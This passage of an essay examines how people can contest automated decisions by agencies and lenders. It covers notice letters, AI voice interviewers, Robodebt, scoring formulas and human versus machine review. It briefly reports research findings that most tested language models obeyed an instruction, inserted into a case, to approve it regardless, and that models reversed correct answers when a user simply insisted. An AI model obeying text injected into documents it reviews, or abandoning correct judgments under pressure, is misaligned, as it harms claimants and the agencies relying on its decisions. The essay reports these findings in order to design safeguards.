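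In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) calls this problem "explanation without evidence" and argues that laws on AI have concentrated on explaining decisions to people while neglecting people's ability to check them. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11.

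This gap is surely larger than the effect of access to evidence. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. Plaintiffs with money and good lawyers are more likely both to get evidence and to win. Stewart accepts that selection explains much of the difference, and uses the figures to show where challenges fail, without claiming that access would have made them succeed.

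Stewart proposes a right to rerun the decision with different inputs, without seeing the code, to find out whether the result changes. The claimant with the brother could delete the second job and see the refusal change to an approval. This improves on a counterfactual in a letter because she chooses what to vary. But she can't test facts that the software has no field for, and a dishonest applicant could find out which lie would work. Stewart would limit access in high-risk areas to licensed representatives, which might reduce cheating but would also exclude people who can't find a representative.

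Some faults don't show up in a single case. Stewart describes a company whose hiring software screened out older applicants. The US employment regulator could show this only by comparing results across many people, and the company settled for $365,000. A rejected applicant could have received a full list of the data about her without learning that the software was rejecting people because of their age.

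People also need help to use the information they get. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. The interviews covered software that prosecutors use as evidence, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Defenders had trouble finding out how developers had tested the software, and judges and jurors tended to trust it. The defenders relied heavily on outside experts, who were hard to find and pay for.

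Several interviewees said that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software closely. Withdrawal may be good for that defendant, but it leaves the software unexamined for the next one. The interviews give only one side's account, and prosecutors may have had other reasons. Still, if trained lawyers with a legal right to see evidence struggle this much, an agency should not expect claimants to manage with a letter alone. The agency could at least print the number of a free advice service on the letter.

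### Signs that notice is failing

An agency that receives few objections may be making good decisions or sending bad letters. If it assumes the former, it also loses a source of information about its own software, since challenges can reveal systemic errors, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out. Several signs suggest that the letters are at fault:

- Letters come back or messages stay unopened, and the agency goes on using the same address.
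- People first learn of a decision from its effects. Two of the claimants who sued in Michigan said they found out when the state took their tax refunds.
- Many appeals arrive after the deadline from people who say they didn't know about the decision.
- People answer the wrong point, for example by sending proof of address when the problem was their income.
- People who have read the letter phone to ask why the agency refused them.
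- The wording would fit almost any refusal. To check, the agency can show the letter to someone who hasn't seen the file and ask what evidence would prove the decision wrong.
- Appeals succeed because of facts that people mentioned by chance, and that nothing in the letter would have prompted them to mention.
- Staff phone a random sample of people who never replied, and many of them turn out to have had a good answer.

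## Collecting facts and reasons: forms, hearings and machine interviewers

A claimant who knows why the agency refused her still has to answer in a form the agency can use. One view is that only another person can draw that answer out. Suppose the woman with her brother's $500 on her file writes back that the refusal makes no sense, because money has been tight ever since her brother moved in. She doesn't know which part of that matters, but a good caseworker would ask where her brother works. A claimant may also have things to say that she would never type into a box but might tell somebody who seemed to understand, for example that she left her last job because the manager harassed her, or that she can't read the agency's letters.

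If this view is right, an agency that automates its questions will lose the facts it most needs. But the view combines three claims, about follow-up questions, relevance and candour, and the evidence differs for each.

### The Supreme Court on written answers

In the late 1960s, New York City gave people a week's notice before it stopped their welfare payments. They could ask a higher official to review the decision and send him a written statement, but they could not appear before him. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. Altagracia Guzman was about to lose hers for not helping the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy did not apply in her case.

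They and others sued, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the city had to let people speak to the decider before ending their benefits. The Court thought it unrealistic to expect most recipients to argue in writing, because they lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. They also couldn't adapt a written argument to the issues the official seemed to find important. The Court considered written statements wholly unsatisfactory when a case depended on whether someone was telling the truth. It did not trust the caseworker to speak for the claimant either, since he had usually gathered the evidence against her. It said a hearing must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

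The first two reasons favor conversation over writing, but they don't require a human interviewer. In 1970 only a person could hold a conversation. Only the point about truthfulness seems to require a person, and it depends on people being good at judging honesty face to face.

The Court's reasoning also depends on who has the information. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court did not require an oral hearing before the government stopped disability benefits, partly because doctors supply much of the evidence and can do it well in writing. Disputes about income or household resemble the one in *Goldberg* more closely, because the claimant usually knows the facts.

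### Four ways of asking

*AI Conversational Interviewing*, by Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, describes a long-standing trade-off in survey research. Fixed questionnaires reach many people but don't let them answer in their own words, while conversations go deeper but cost far more. Language models may ease this trade-off. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Jackson, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a system that conducts surveys by phone. They report that voice AI works better than older automated phone lines when people interrupt or correct themselves. This matters when people explain a complicated income, because they often have to correct themselves.

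The table compares the options for an agency. The entries are judgments, and a badly run hearing can be worse than a good form.

| | Fixed form | Free text | Live hearing | Conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Only those the designer planned | None | Yes, if the official has the time and curiosity | Yes |
| Help with relevance | Good for common facts, none for unusual ones | None, unless the letter gave the grounds | Good if the official has read the file | Good only if the system has the file and the rule |
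| Candour | Good for embarrassing facts, but no room to explain | Depends on how well the person writes | Varies with the official | Perhaps good for embarrassing facts, but some people won't talk to it |
| Cost | Lowest | Cheap to collect, slow to read | Highest | Cheap to run, slow to review |
| Record | Tidy but thin | The person's own words | Often just the official's notes | A full transcript, perhaps with errors |

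*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a machine interviewer can converse fluently and still ask irrelevant questions or reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than people without them, partly because they often left out details the models needed. This supports the claim that people don't know which facts are relevant. It also suggests that an agency's chatbot should ask claimants for the relevant facts rather than rely on them to mention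 those facts unprompted.

Most of the evidence suggests that people are more candid with a form or a machine than with a human interviewer, perhaps because they prefer an interviewer that can't judge them. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed recent university graduates and checked their answers against the university's records. Graduates who filled in a web form reported more sensitive facts, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to a human interviewer by phone. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was operating it, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

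None of these people risked losing anything by being honest. A claimant who suspects that the agency's fraud team will search the transcript has reason to be guarded with a machine, perhaps more than with a clerk who takes a few notes. She may also need encouragement to describe something more painful than a bad grade, such as violence at home.

### AI interviews for 40,000 job applications

The largest test of a machine interviewer comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly split 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It sent 13,557 to human recruiters for interview and 40,103 to an AI voice agent, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

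The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI. It used the same guide as the recruiters, which had up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always decided whether to offer them a job.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. They were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people who merely sounded good.

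The transcripts suggest that the difference came from the AI's consistency. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42 percent of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39 percent of the human interviews. That gap is small, and most interviews of both kinds fell short of the standard. Jabarian and Henkel argue that some of the variation in what applicants reveal is noise that arises because recruiters ask questions in different ways, and that the AI reduces this noise while still responding to each applicant.

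But the experiment changed more than the interviewer. A recruiter who conducted an interview also judged it afterwards, whereas the AI's interviews went to a recruiter who had not taken part. Some of the extra offers could come from separating the asking from the judging, which an agency could also do with two humans. (Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.)

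About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 percent of the interviews. A company with a steady supply of applicants can tolerate this. If 600 people contested a refusal at the invented benefits agency, the same rates would mean 30 people hanging up and 42 having trouble with the call. The agency can't treat either group as having dropped their claims.

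When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. This is mildly encouraging for the people *Goldberg* was concerned about, who struggle to put their case in writing. The lower-scoring applicants may have found the AI less intimidating, or just more convenient.

A job interview is still very different from a dispute with the body that refused you. The company and a good applicant both gain if she shows her strengths, while a benefits agency may save money if a claimant explains herself badly. The recruiters knew beforehand which 14 topics mattered, but the fact that decides a claimant's case may be one that nobody planned for, like the missing foot. No applicant in the experiment had to contradict an official record or find documents to prove a point. Most were in their twenties with some customer service experience,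 so they were unusually good at talking on the phone. Jabarian himself said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles. Routine questions about income, dates and household members arguably fit that description, but a claimant's argument that the rule should not apply to her does not.

### When an interview makes the decision worse

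Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, found that talking to someone can make decisions about them worse, whereas the case for live hearings assumes that it helps officials decide.

Researchers asked 76 students to predict other students' grade averages for a semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes, asking whatever they liked within the rules of their group, and then made a prediction. Most also made a prediction about a second student whom they never met. In both cases they knew the student's previous grades, which the researchers told them were the best statistical predictor. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the real grades without an interview, and 0.31 with one. Participants would have done better to ignore the interview and use the previous average as their prediction, which had a correlation of 0.65.

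In one group, the students being interviewed secretly gave random answers during the second half. They chose between yes and no from the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers rated the information they got at least as highly as did interviewers who had received honest answers. In a second experiment, 64 people watched recorded interviews, then learned that half the recordings contained random answers and guessed which kind they had seen. They mistook 19 of the 32 random interviews for honest ones.

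This undermines *Goldberg*'s point about truthfulness. If people can build a convincing picture of someone from random answers, an official's feeling that a claimant is honest is weak evidence. Dana and colleagues also consider the best defence of open-ended interviews, which is that they might reveal a rare fact like Meehl's broken leg. They accept that catching a few such facts could outweigh many small mistakes, but doubt that interviewers can tell a real one from a false alarm.

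The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that people overrate them. The first experiment used only five interviewees, and in the second, watching an interview neither helped nor hurt. Dana and colleagues attributed the harm to dilution, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on good information, but *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* found no such effect among 796 people who were also predicting grades.

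More importantly, predicting a grade differs from establishing a fact. Nobody at the interview knew what the student's grades would be, so the interviewer could only form an impression. The claimant does know whether the second job is hers, and the agency can check her answer with the employer. The experiment therefore supports using hearings to collect checkable statements, and distrusting the official's general impression, whether kindly or hostile.

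### Robodebt: correct answers that produced false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a programme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight. The department compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period, much as Michigan's did with quarterly wages, and the department demanded repayment.

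A man who earned A$13,000 between July and December and then lost his job would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight while he was living on benefits.

The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) and describes failures at almost every stage of collecting the facts. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by reading the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, requiring the employer to give details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left people to disprove the figures themselves.

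Many could not, because the department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

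Replying could be just as harmful as staying silent. The online system showed people their employer's name and the total they had earned, and asked them to confirm it. The total was often right, so they confirmed it, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. Even a correct total was useless for deciding what anyone owed. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. By contrast, officials told one youth worker on irregular shifts to guess each fortnight's earnings. A large debt followed, and payslips sent in later did not change it.

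The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that departments had hidden the legal problem from outsiders. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Better ways of collecting people's facts and reasons won't help an agency that doesn't want to hear them.

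Robodebt went wrong when the department removed its staff from the process, but that doesn't prove that only humans can collect facts. The staff's main advantage was that they got payroll records from employers. A sympathetic official who averaged the same totals would have produced the same debts, and one extra question on the screen, "When did you start and stop working there?", would have exposed many of the errors. The commission still wanted more human contact, and recommended letting people choose between online, phone and in-person channels, with more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

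### Does the interviewer have to be human?

For most factual disputes, probably not. The interviewer has to know what is on the file and which rule the agency applied, and must be able to follow up an unexpected answer. A conversational system can do this if the agency gives it that information. For the woman with the $500, it could begin with the entry most likely to be wrong:

1. "Our records show $500 a month from a second job. Is that job yours?"
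2. When she says no, it asks whether anyone in her household works for that employer.
3. It asks what proof she has, and if she has none, the agency requests the record from the employer.
4. It asks whether anything else has changed recently, in case the problem is one that nobody thought of.
5. It reads back the statement it will put on her file, and she corrects it.

The third step is easy to forget because it makes work for the agency instead of the claimant. The last step gives the claimant some control over the record and produces a short list of checkable statements that a reviewer can read without going through the whole conversation. This matters for the budget because, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by humans.

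A person is still necessary for claimants who refuse to speak to a machine, can't make themselves understood by one, or need someone to sit with them while they work out what to say. A person is also necessary when a claimant gives an unusual reason, because a model may record it accurately, but someone has to recognize that it raises a question the people who wrote the rule never considered. The agency should offer a person at the start of the call, because someone who has already failed with the machine may not try again. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite a study of social media users who tried to appeal moderation decisions and complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no way to reach a human.

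Offering both kinds of interview need not cost much. At the invented agency, 80 percent of the people who contest with a decisive fact communicate it in usable form, which leads to about 40 corrections a year. If a proper conversation raised this to 95 percent, there would be about 48. Giving all 600 people who contest a $100 hearing would cost $60,000, or nearly $8,000 for each additional correction. If a machine interviewed everyone for $5 each and one person in five went on to a human hearing, the total would be $15,000, or about $2,000 per additional correction, before counting the time to review transcripts. The saving disappears if the machine misses facts that a human would catch, so the agency should first give a random sample of people both kinds of interview and compare what each one finds.

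## Making the decision able to change

A good interview gives the agency a list of checkable statements, but they can't affect the decision until the system uses them. With fixed rules or a statistical model, someone has to copy each statement into a field and run the system again, and anything without a field stays in the file as text. A language model can process the whole statement, but nobody has set in advance how much each part will count.

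Even a correct entry in the right field can produce a wrong result. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that programmers sometimes mistranslate a policy into code or fill a gap in the policy with their own guess.

### A missed payment worth five points

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 50:

score = 40 + 2 × years in job − 5 × missed payments

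A borrower with six years in her job and one missed payment scores 40 + 12 − 5 = 47, so the lender refuses her. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the lender deletes it, her score rises to 52 and she gets the loan. But if she missed the payment because she was in hospital, her record is accurate. The formula has no term for hospital stays, so her score stays at 47 however well she documents what happened.

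In general, a correction reverses a refusal only if its weighted effect is large enough to close the gap between the score and the threshold:

weight × change in the variable ≥ threshold − score

The borrower is 3 points short, and deleting a missed payment adds 5. If the error had been in her job history, with six years recorded instead of seven, correcting it would have added only 2 points and she would still have failed.

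Two corrections can together change a decision that neither would change alone. A borrower with six years in her job and two wrongly recorded missed payments scores 42. Deleting one missed payment raises her score to 47, which is still too low, but deleting both raises it to 52, which is enough. A lender that handles her disputes separately, and closes each because it "would not change the result", will wrongly refuse her. The lender should enter every valid correction before calculating the score.

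In more complicated models, the weight of a missed payment may depend on the rest of the file, so there is no single weight to put into the condition. The lender can still rerun the model on the corrected record, which is safer than letting staff guess whether a correction matters.

### Letting in the hospital stay

The lender could add a variable for payments missed during a hospital stay and estimate its weight from past borrowers. If such payments turned out to lower a score by one point instead of five, she would score 51 and pass. But a lender that has never recorded hospital stays would need years of new data first, and some circumstances are too rare for any lender to estimate their effect. An insurer, for example, needs enough customers living near a badly designed road junction to learn that the junction causes accidents.

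A new variable also uses her reason only to predict whether she will default. If people who have been in hospital default more often, perhaps because they are still ill, the variable's weight might be minus seven, and her explanation would lower her score to 45. She was arguing that she was not to blame, which is different from claiming that she is a good risk.

The lender could act on that argument by adding an exception rule that disregards any payment missed while the borrower was in hospital. This would raise her score to 52 at once and require no past data. The state laws that protect bereaved drivers from higher premiums work similarly. But such a rule covers only what its drafters foresaw, so it would not help a mother who missed a payment while staying with her sick child. Drafters could instead excuse anything beyond a person's control, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?*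 points out that most characteristics, such as income, are only partly the result of a person's choices.

An official with the power to override the score could help the mother too. But another official might refuse someone with the same story, and overrides can make decisions less accurate overall. If officials don't write down their reasons, nobody can turn a good override into a rule.

Finally, a language model could read the borrower's letter. It could decide the whole case, or it could just find the dates of her hospital stay, match them to the missed payment, and leave the decision to an exception rule. The second job is much narrower, and a person can easily check it. A model that decides the whole case may be influenced by how well she writes.

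These methods work best together. The lender can write exceptions for common reasons, send cases with unusual reasons to an official, and add a new exception when officials keep granting the same override.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Once a hospital stay is worth five points, people who were never in hospital have a reason to claim one. Suppose the lender has refused 1,000 borrowers who each have one missed payment and would pass without it, and that 100 of them were in hospital when they missed it. If the lender asks for no proof and a third of the other 900 falsely claim a hospital stay, it will accept 300 false claims along with the 100 true ones. Asking for a discharge letter would stop most of the false claims.

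Evidence doesn't stop people from gaming the formula, which means changing a variable without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. A borrower could apply the week before she resigns from her job and keep her 12 points, even though everything she tells the lender is true. To prevent this, the lender would need variables closer to the causes of repayment.

Asking people for evidence also affects how those who don't provide it are judged. Some car insurers offer lower prices to people who install a device that records careful driving. Suppose four drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year, and it can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them $700. The $400 and $600 drivers install the device and pay what they cost. The remaining two cost $900 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $900. The $800 driver now has a reason to install the device as well,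 which leaves the last driver paying $1,000. Economists call this unravelling. Although the device is voluntary, refusing it now looks like a sign of bad driving.

The inference is wrong about anyone who withholds information for another reason. A $400 driver who refuses the device because it tracks her movements would also pay $1,000.

The same can happen to borrowers who can't get documents. Suppose 40 of the 100 who were in hospital have no discharge letter, perhaps because they were treated abroad or left a violent home without their papers. The other 60 send theirs. If the lender treats silence as proof that there was no hospital stay, it will be right for about 96 percent of the 940 people who send nothing, but wrong for all 40 who needed the exception. Michigan's agency could infer little from silence because so many people never saw its letters. Here silence is good evidence on average,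 which makes the harm to the 40 easier to overlook.

The lender could reduce this harm by requesting hospital records itself, with the borrower's permission, or by accepting other evidence, such as an appointment message or a social worker's statement. It could also accept borrowers' claims without evidence and check a random sample. If a false claim is worth $1,000 and the lender checks one in five, the penalty has to be at least $4,000 to make lying unprofitable (0.8 × $1,000 = 0.2 × $4,000). Penalties that large are dangerous when the checker may mistake a borrower's confusion for fraud.

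### How language models respond to arguments

A language model that reads appeals should respond to relevant facts and good arguments, and ignore length, polish and insistence. How well current models do this depends a lot on whether they have a clear rule to apply.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models nine cases with explicit rules, covering grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one case, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. Some versions added a vivid story of hardship and danger, some added an equally long passage on a neutral subject, and some raised the credit score to 700.

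Across all cases, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by only −0.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 1.4). When the relevant evidence changed, the models responded correctly 82 percent of the time. They were almost always correct in loan and triage cases, but only 44 and 55 percent of the time in two grade appeals that depended on ambiguous documents.

This is encouraging for the borrower whose bank made a mistake, but it doesn't help the one who was in hospital, because a model that ignores hardship when the rule doesn't mention it will ignore her reason too. In an additional set of immigration cases, Chun and Elkins left out rules with many waivers, where a personal story might legitimately affect the result, so we can learn little from their experiment about how well models handle valid reasons for an exception.

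Seven of the eight models also complied when the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve the case regardless. An agency has to make sure that a sentence in a claimant's letter can't work as an instruction to the model.

Models respond strongly to reasons when they have no rule to apply. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. On average, people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatized cause, such as drinking. People in this third group received $795 more when they said they had started treatment or taken similar steps. Differences by race were much smaller, averaging $121 even when the comparison was disguised.

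The models' choices follow a pattern that surveys have found in public opinion about who deserves help. But the law that creates a benefit may not make eligibility depend on who is to blame for the need, and a model that favors blameless applicants would be adding that condition. It would also penalize honesty, since an applicant who admits to drinking would do worse than one who leaves it out. Sympathy can also affect legal decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that several newer models showed a sympathy effect absent from the original experiment, though it was not consistent across models.

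*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied legal questions on which experts disagree. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had been divided. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. The stronger advocate won about 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model judge, regardless of which side it argued.

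That isn't necessarily a fault, because a hearing is pointless if nothing can persuade the decision-maker. The content of the arguments seems to have had some effect, since advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. It is hard to say how persuadable a good judge would be, because two law graduates agreed on which argument was better in only 100 of 180 pairs.

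Reversing the order of the arguments, which should not matter, changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The 58 percent came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. It had otherwise seemed the hardest to sway with good advocacy, but it was probably close to guessing. An agency that tests only whether a model resists persuasion could choose one that can't follow an argument.

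An appeal raises a further problem, because the model may already have decided. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. The table shows how often the models switched to the challenger's answer, averaged across models.

| How the model received the challenge | Switched when its first answer was wrong | Switched when its first answer was right |
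|---|---|---|
| Both answers together, for comparison | 56% | 31% |
| A follow-up message with full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| A follow-up message asking it to assess a bare answer | 32% | 16% |
| A follow-up message that "the answer should be" something else | 93% | 76% |

Comparing the two answers side by side was the best way to separate good challenges from bad ones. Insisting without giving reasons changed the models' answers most often, but it overturned three quarters of their correct answers.

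These results would be worse at the invented agency, where four refusals in five are correct. If all 2,000 refused claimants simply insisted, and the model reversed its decisions at the same rates, it would correct about 372 wrong denials and create about 1,211 wrong grants. The tested models are from 2024 and 2025, and exam questions are not benefit claims, so these figures only indicate a risk. But Suttle and Lillis found a similar problem in one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed its original view in 11 percent of trials after reading an argument against it, and in 55 percent when the prompt also included its earlier decision. Some other models became less likely to change their view. Presenting the original decision and the objection together in a new session is therefore safer than continuing the old conversation.

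Evidence on length and wording is mixed, and most of it comes from models that grade other models' answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that length biased all five models it tested, though the order of answers hardly affects 2026 models in this task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found only a tiny effect of length in 21 models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models preferred padded answers and one preferred shorter ones. The wording of the agency's instructions matters too, since *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rephrasing instructions without changing their meaning made 25 models less consistent on all four tasks.

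An agency can correct for these biases only if it tests the model it uses. It could write pairs of letters that contain the same facts but differ in length or in the quality of their English, and check whether the decisions match.

### One objection, many cases

Correcting a file changes one person's result, but changing the rule or fixing the data source can change the result for everyone with the same problem, including people who never objected.

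Suppose the borrower's bank had a computer failure on 3 March and marked every payment due that day as missed. If the lender only deletes her entry, the other affected borrowers stay refused. To find them, it has to treat her objection as information about its data:

1. It logs the disputed entry, where it came from, and why the objection succeeded.
2. It searches for other files with a missed payment at the same bank on the same date.
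3. It reruns those decisions and contacts everyone whose result changes.
4. It gets the bank to repair the data, so that the next update does not bring the error back.

This could make a large difference at the invented agency, where individual objections correct only about 40 of the 400 wrong denials. Suppose a faulty payroll feed caused 90 of the 400, including eight of those 40. Tracing the fault would correct the other 82 and bring the total corrected to 122. Those 82 people would not have to write a letter, find a document, or even know that anything was wrong.

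A fault shared by many cases can go uncorrected for years. In the British Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. Comparing their cases might have raised suspicion of the software much earlier.

Caseworkers and advice organizations are well placed to make such comparisons. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties. An agency could let an advice organization file one objection for everyone affected by the same fault.

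Reasons are harder to trace than errors. The lender has no record of who was in hospital, so it would have to write to everyone it refused over a missed payment and ask. The official who made the exception may also be unable to amend the rule, in which case the log has to go to someone who can.

A rule change also needs testing, because it can help people the objection wasn't about. If the lender cut the penalty for every missed payment from five points to two, the borrower who was in hospital would score 50 and pass. So would someone with the same job history who missed a payment through carelessness. Running the proposed rule on past applications would show how many people it would accept and how many of them later defaulted, although the lender won't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

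Logging matters even more if the agency trains a model to imitate past decisions. Unless someone also corrects the archive, the model will learn from the original refusals and may repeat them.

### Signs that nobody uses the input

An agency can invite objections, thank people for them and still leave no way for them to affect anything. Some signs of this are visible to claimants, and others only to staff or auditors:

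- The disputed entry still has its old value a month after the agency accepted the correction.
- The reply repeats the original refusal and doesn't mention anything the claimant added.
- The same system reconsiders the case using the same data. People also see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, according to research that Lyons and colleagues cite.
- Nobody on the staff can explain what happens to text in the "anything else?" box.
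- Computer logs show that reviewers close cases without opening the attachments.
- Corrected figures sometimes change a result, but no argument ever has.
- Staff submit a test case with a fact that should reverse the refusal, and the refusal stands.
- An official approves a claim, and the next automatic update cancels it.
- Officials grant the same exception every month, but nobody has proposed changing the rule.

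## Choosing who reviews the case: a person, a machine or both

A borrower has told the lender that she was in hospital when she missed her payment, and the statement is now on her file. To decide whether it changes the result, the lender could use an official, a language model, or an official who starts from a model's draft. Many people feel that only the official is acceptable. Some of their reasons are about making fewer mistakes, but others would still apply if the model made no more mistakes than the official.

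### Arguments for a human reviewer

The most practical argument for human review is that people can respond to things no designer foresaw. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as low-risk if they also had asthma. Such patients had done well in the past because doctors gave them much better care. A doctor who knows this will not send them home, but the model had learned only that they tended to survive. This argument is about outcomes, so its strength depends on how well the alternative performs. It is very strong against fixed rules and weaker against language models, which can also process an unexpected explanation.

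Another argument appeals to individual justice, the idea that people deserve to be assessed case by case as unique individuals (Binns 2019, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*). A lender's model scores the borrower by comparing her with earlier borrowers. Individual justice requires judging her case on its own merits, without generalizing from other people's. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice. This argument does not depend on outcomes, because a score could predict her behaviour correctly without anyone having considered her case.

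But officials generalize too. An official who has seen fifty forged discharge letters will look harder at the next one, and probably should. Binns also identifies two problems with building individual justice into an automated system. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and people receive unequal amounts of it if human judgment reaches only some cases.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that whoever judges a person should be open to the same kind of judgment. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be a defendant herself, so she decides aware that it might have been her. They call this role-reversibility and connect it to self-government. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Role-reversibility gives a reason to keep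 some human judges even if machines become better by every measure of results.

Role-reversibility suits the criminal jury, which is their main example, better than a benefits office. A salaried official of 30 may be very unlikely ever to claim the disability benefit she administers. If role-reversibility matters because it makes those in power judge with care, or because it keeps citizens in control of the rules, there may be other ways to achieve this. For example, a panel of citizens that included benefit claimants could approve the rules that the software applies.

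The last argument is that an official can be held accountable. She can explain what she did, and her employer can discipline her if she did it badly. People who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it, which could improve outcomes. Accountability also gives a wronged person someone to complain to, which matters to them even if the complaint changes nothing.

Accountability fails when the official has no real control. If she signs a hundred computer-generated refusals an hour, the software's vendor can say that a human made the final decision, the agency can blame her for missing the error, and nobody fixes the software. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call a system "skeuomorphic" when it appears to involve human judgment but does not. They argue that such systems confuse people and deprive them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. A claimant who thinks an official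 weighed her letter will write a more persuasive one, when she should be disputing the entry for her brother's job.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines whether any of this could justify a legal right to have a person decide. People take part in every automated decision by choosing the system's goal and its data, so a right to some human involvement would be trivial. He therefore takes the right to mean a person's judgment after the machine has classified someone.

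Huq begins with accuracy. American constitutional law requires procedures that keep the risk of error acceptable across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. By that standard, accuracy favors machines if they make fewer mistakes, and Huq thinks they usually do in tasks that either a person or a machine could perform. He takes seriously the worry that a machine's errors may fall mostly on one racial group, but notes that human errors can be just as uneven and more frequent.

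Huq next considers whether participation matters for its own sake. The law seems to protect it most clearly in criminal trials, where defendants may choose their lawyers or represent themselves. Huq thinks these rights mainly protect the choice of who speaks for you, because courts tightly restrict what defendants who represent themselves can do. He also doubts that a human decider shows more respect than a machine. An official who judges you in a few minutes, hears about your failings and perhaps takes a dislike to you can be more humiliating than software. He suggests that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. He also argues that the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decider, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

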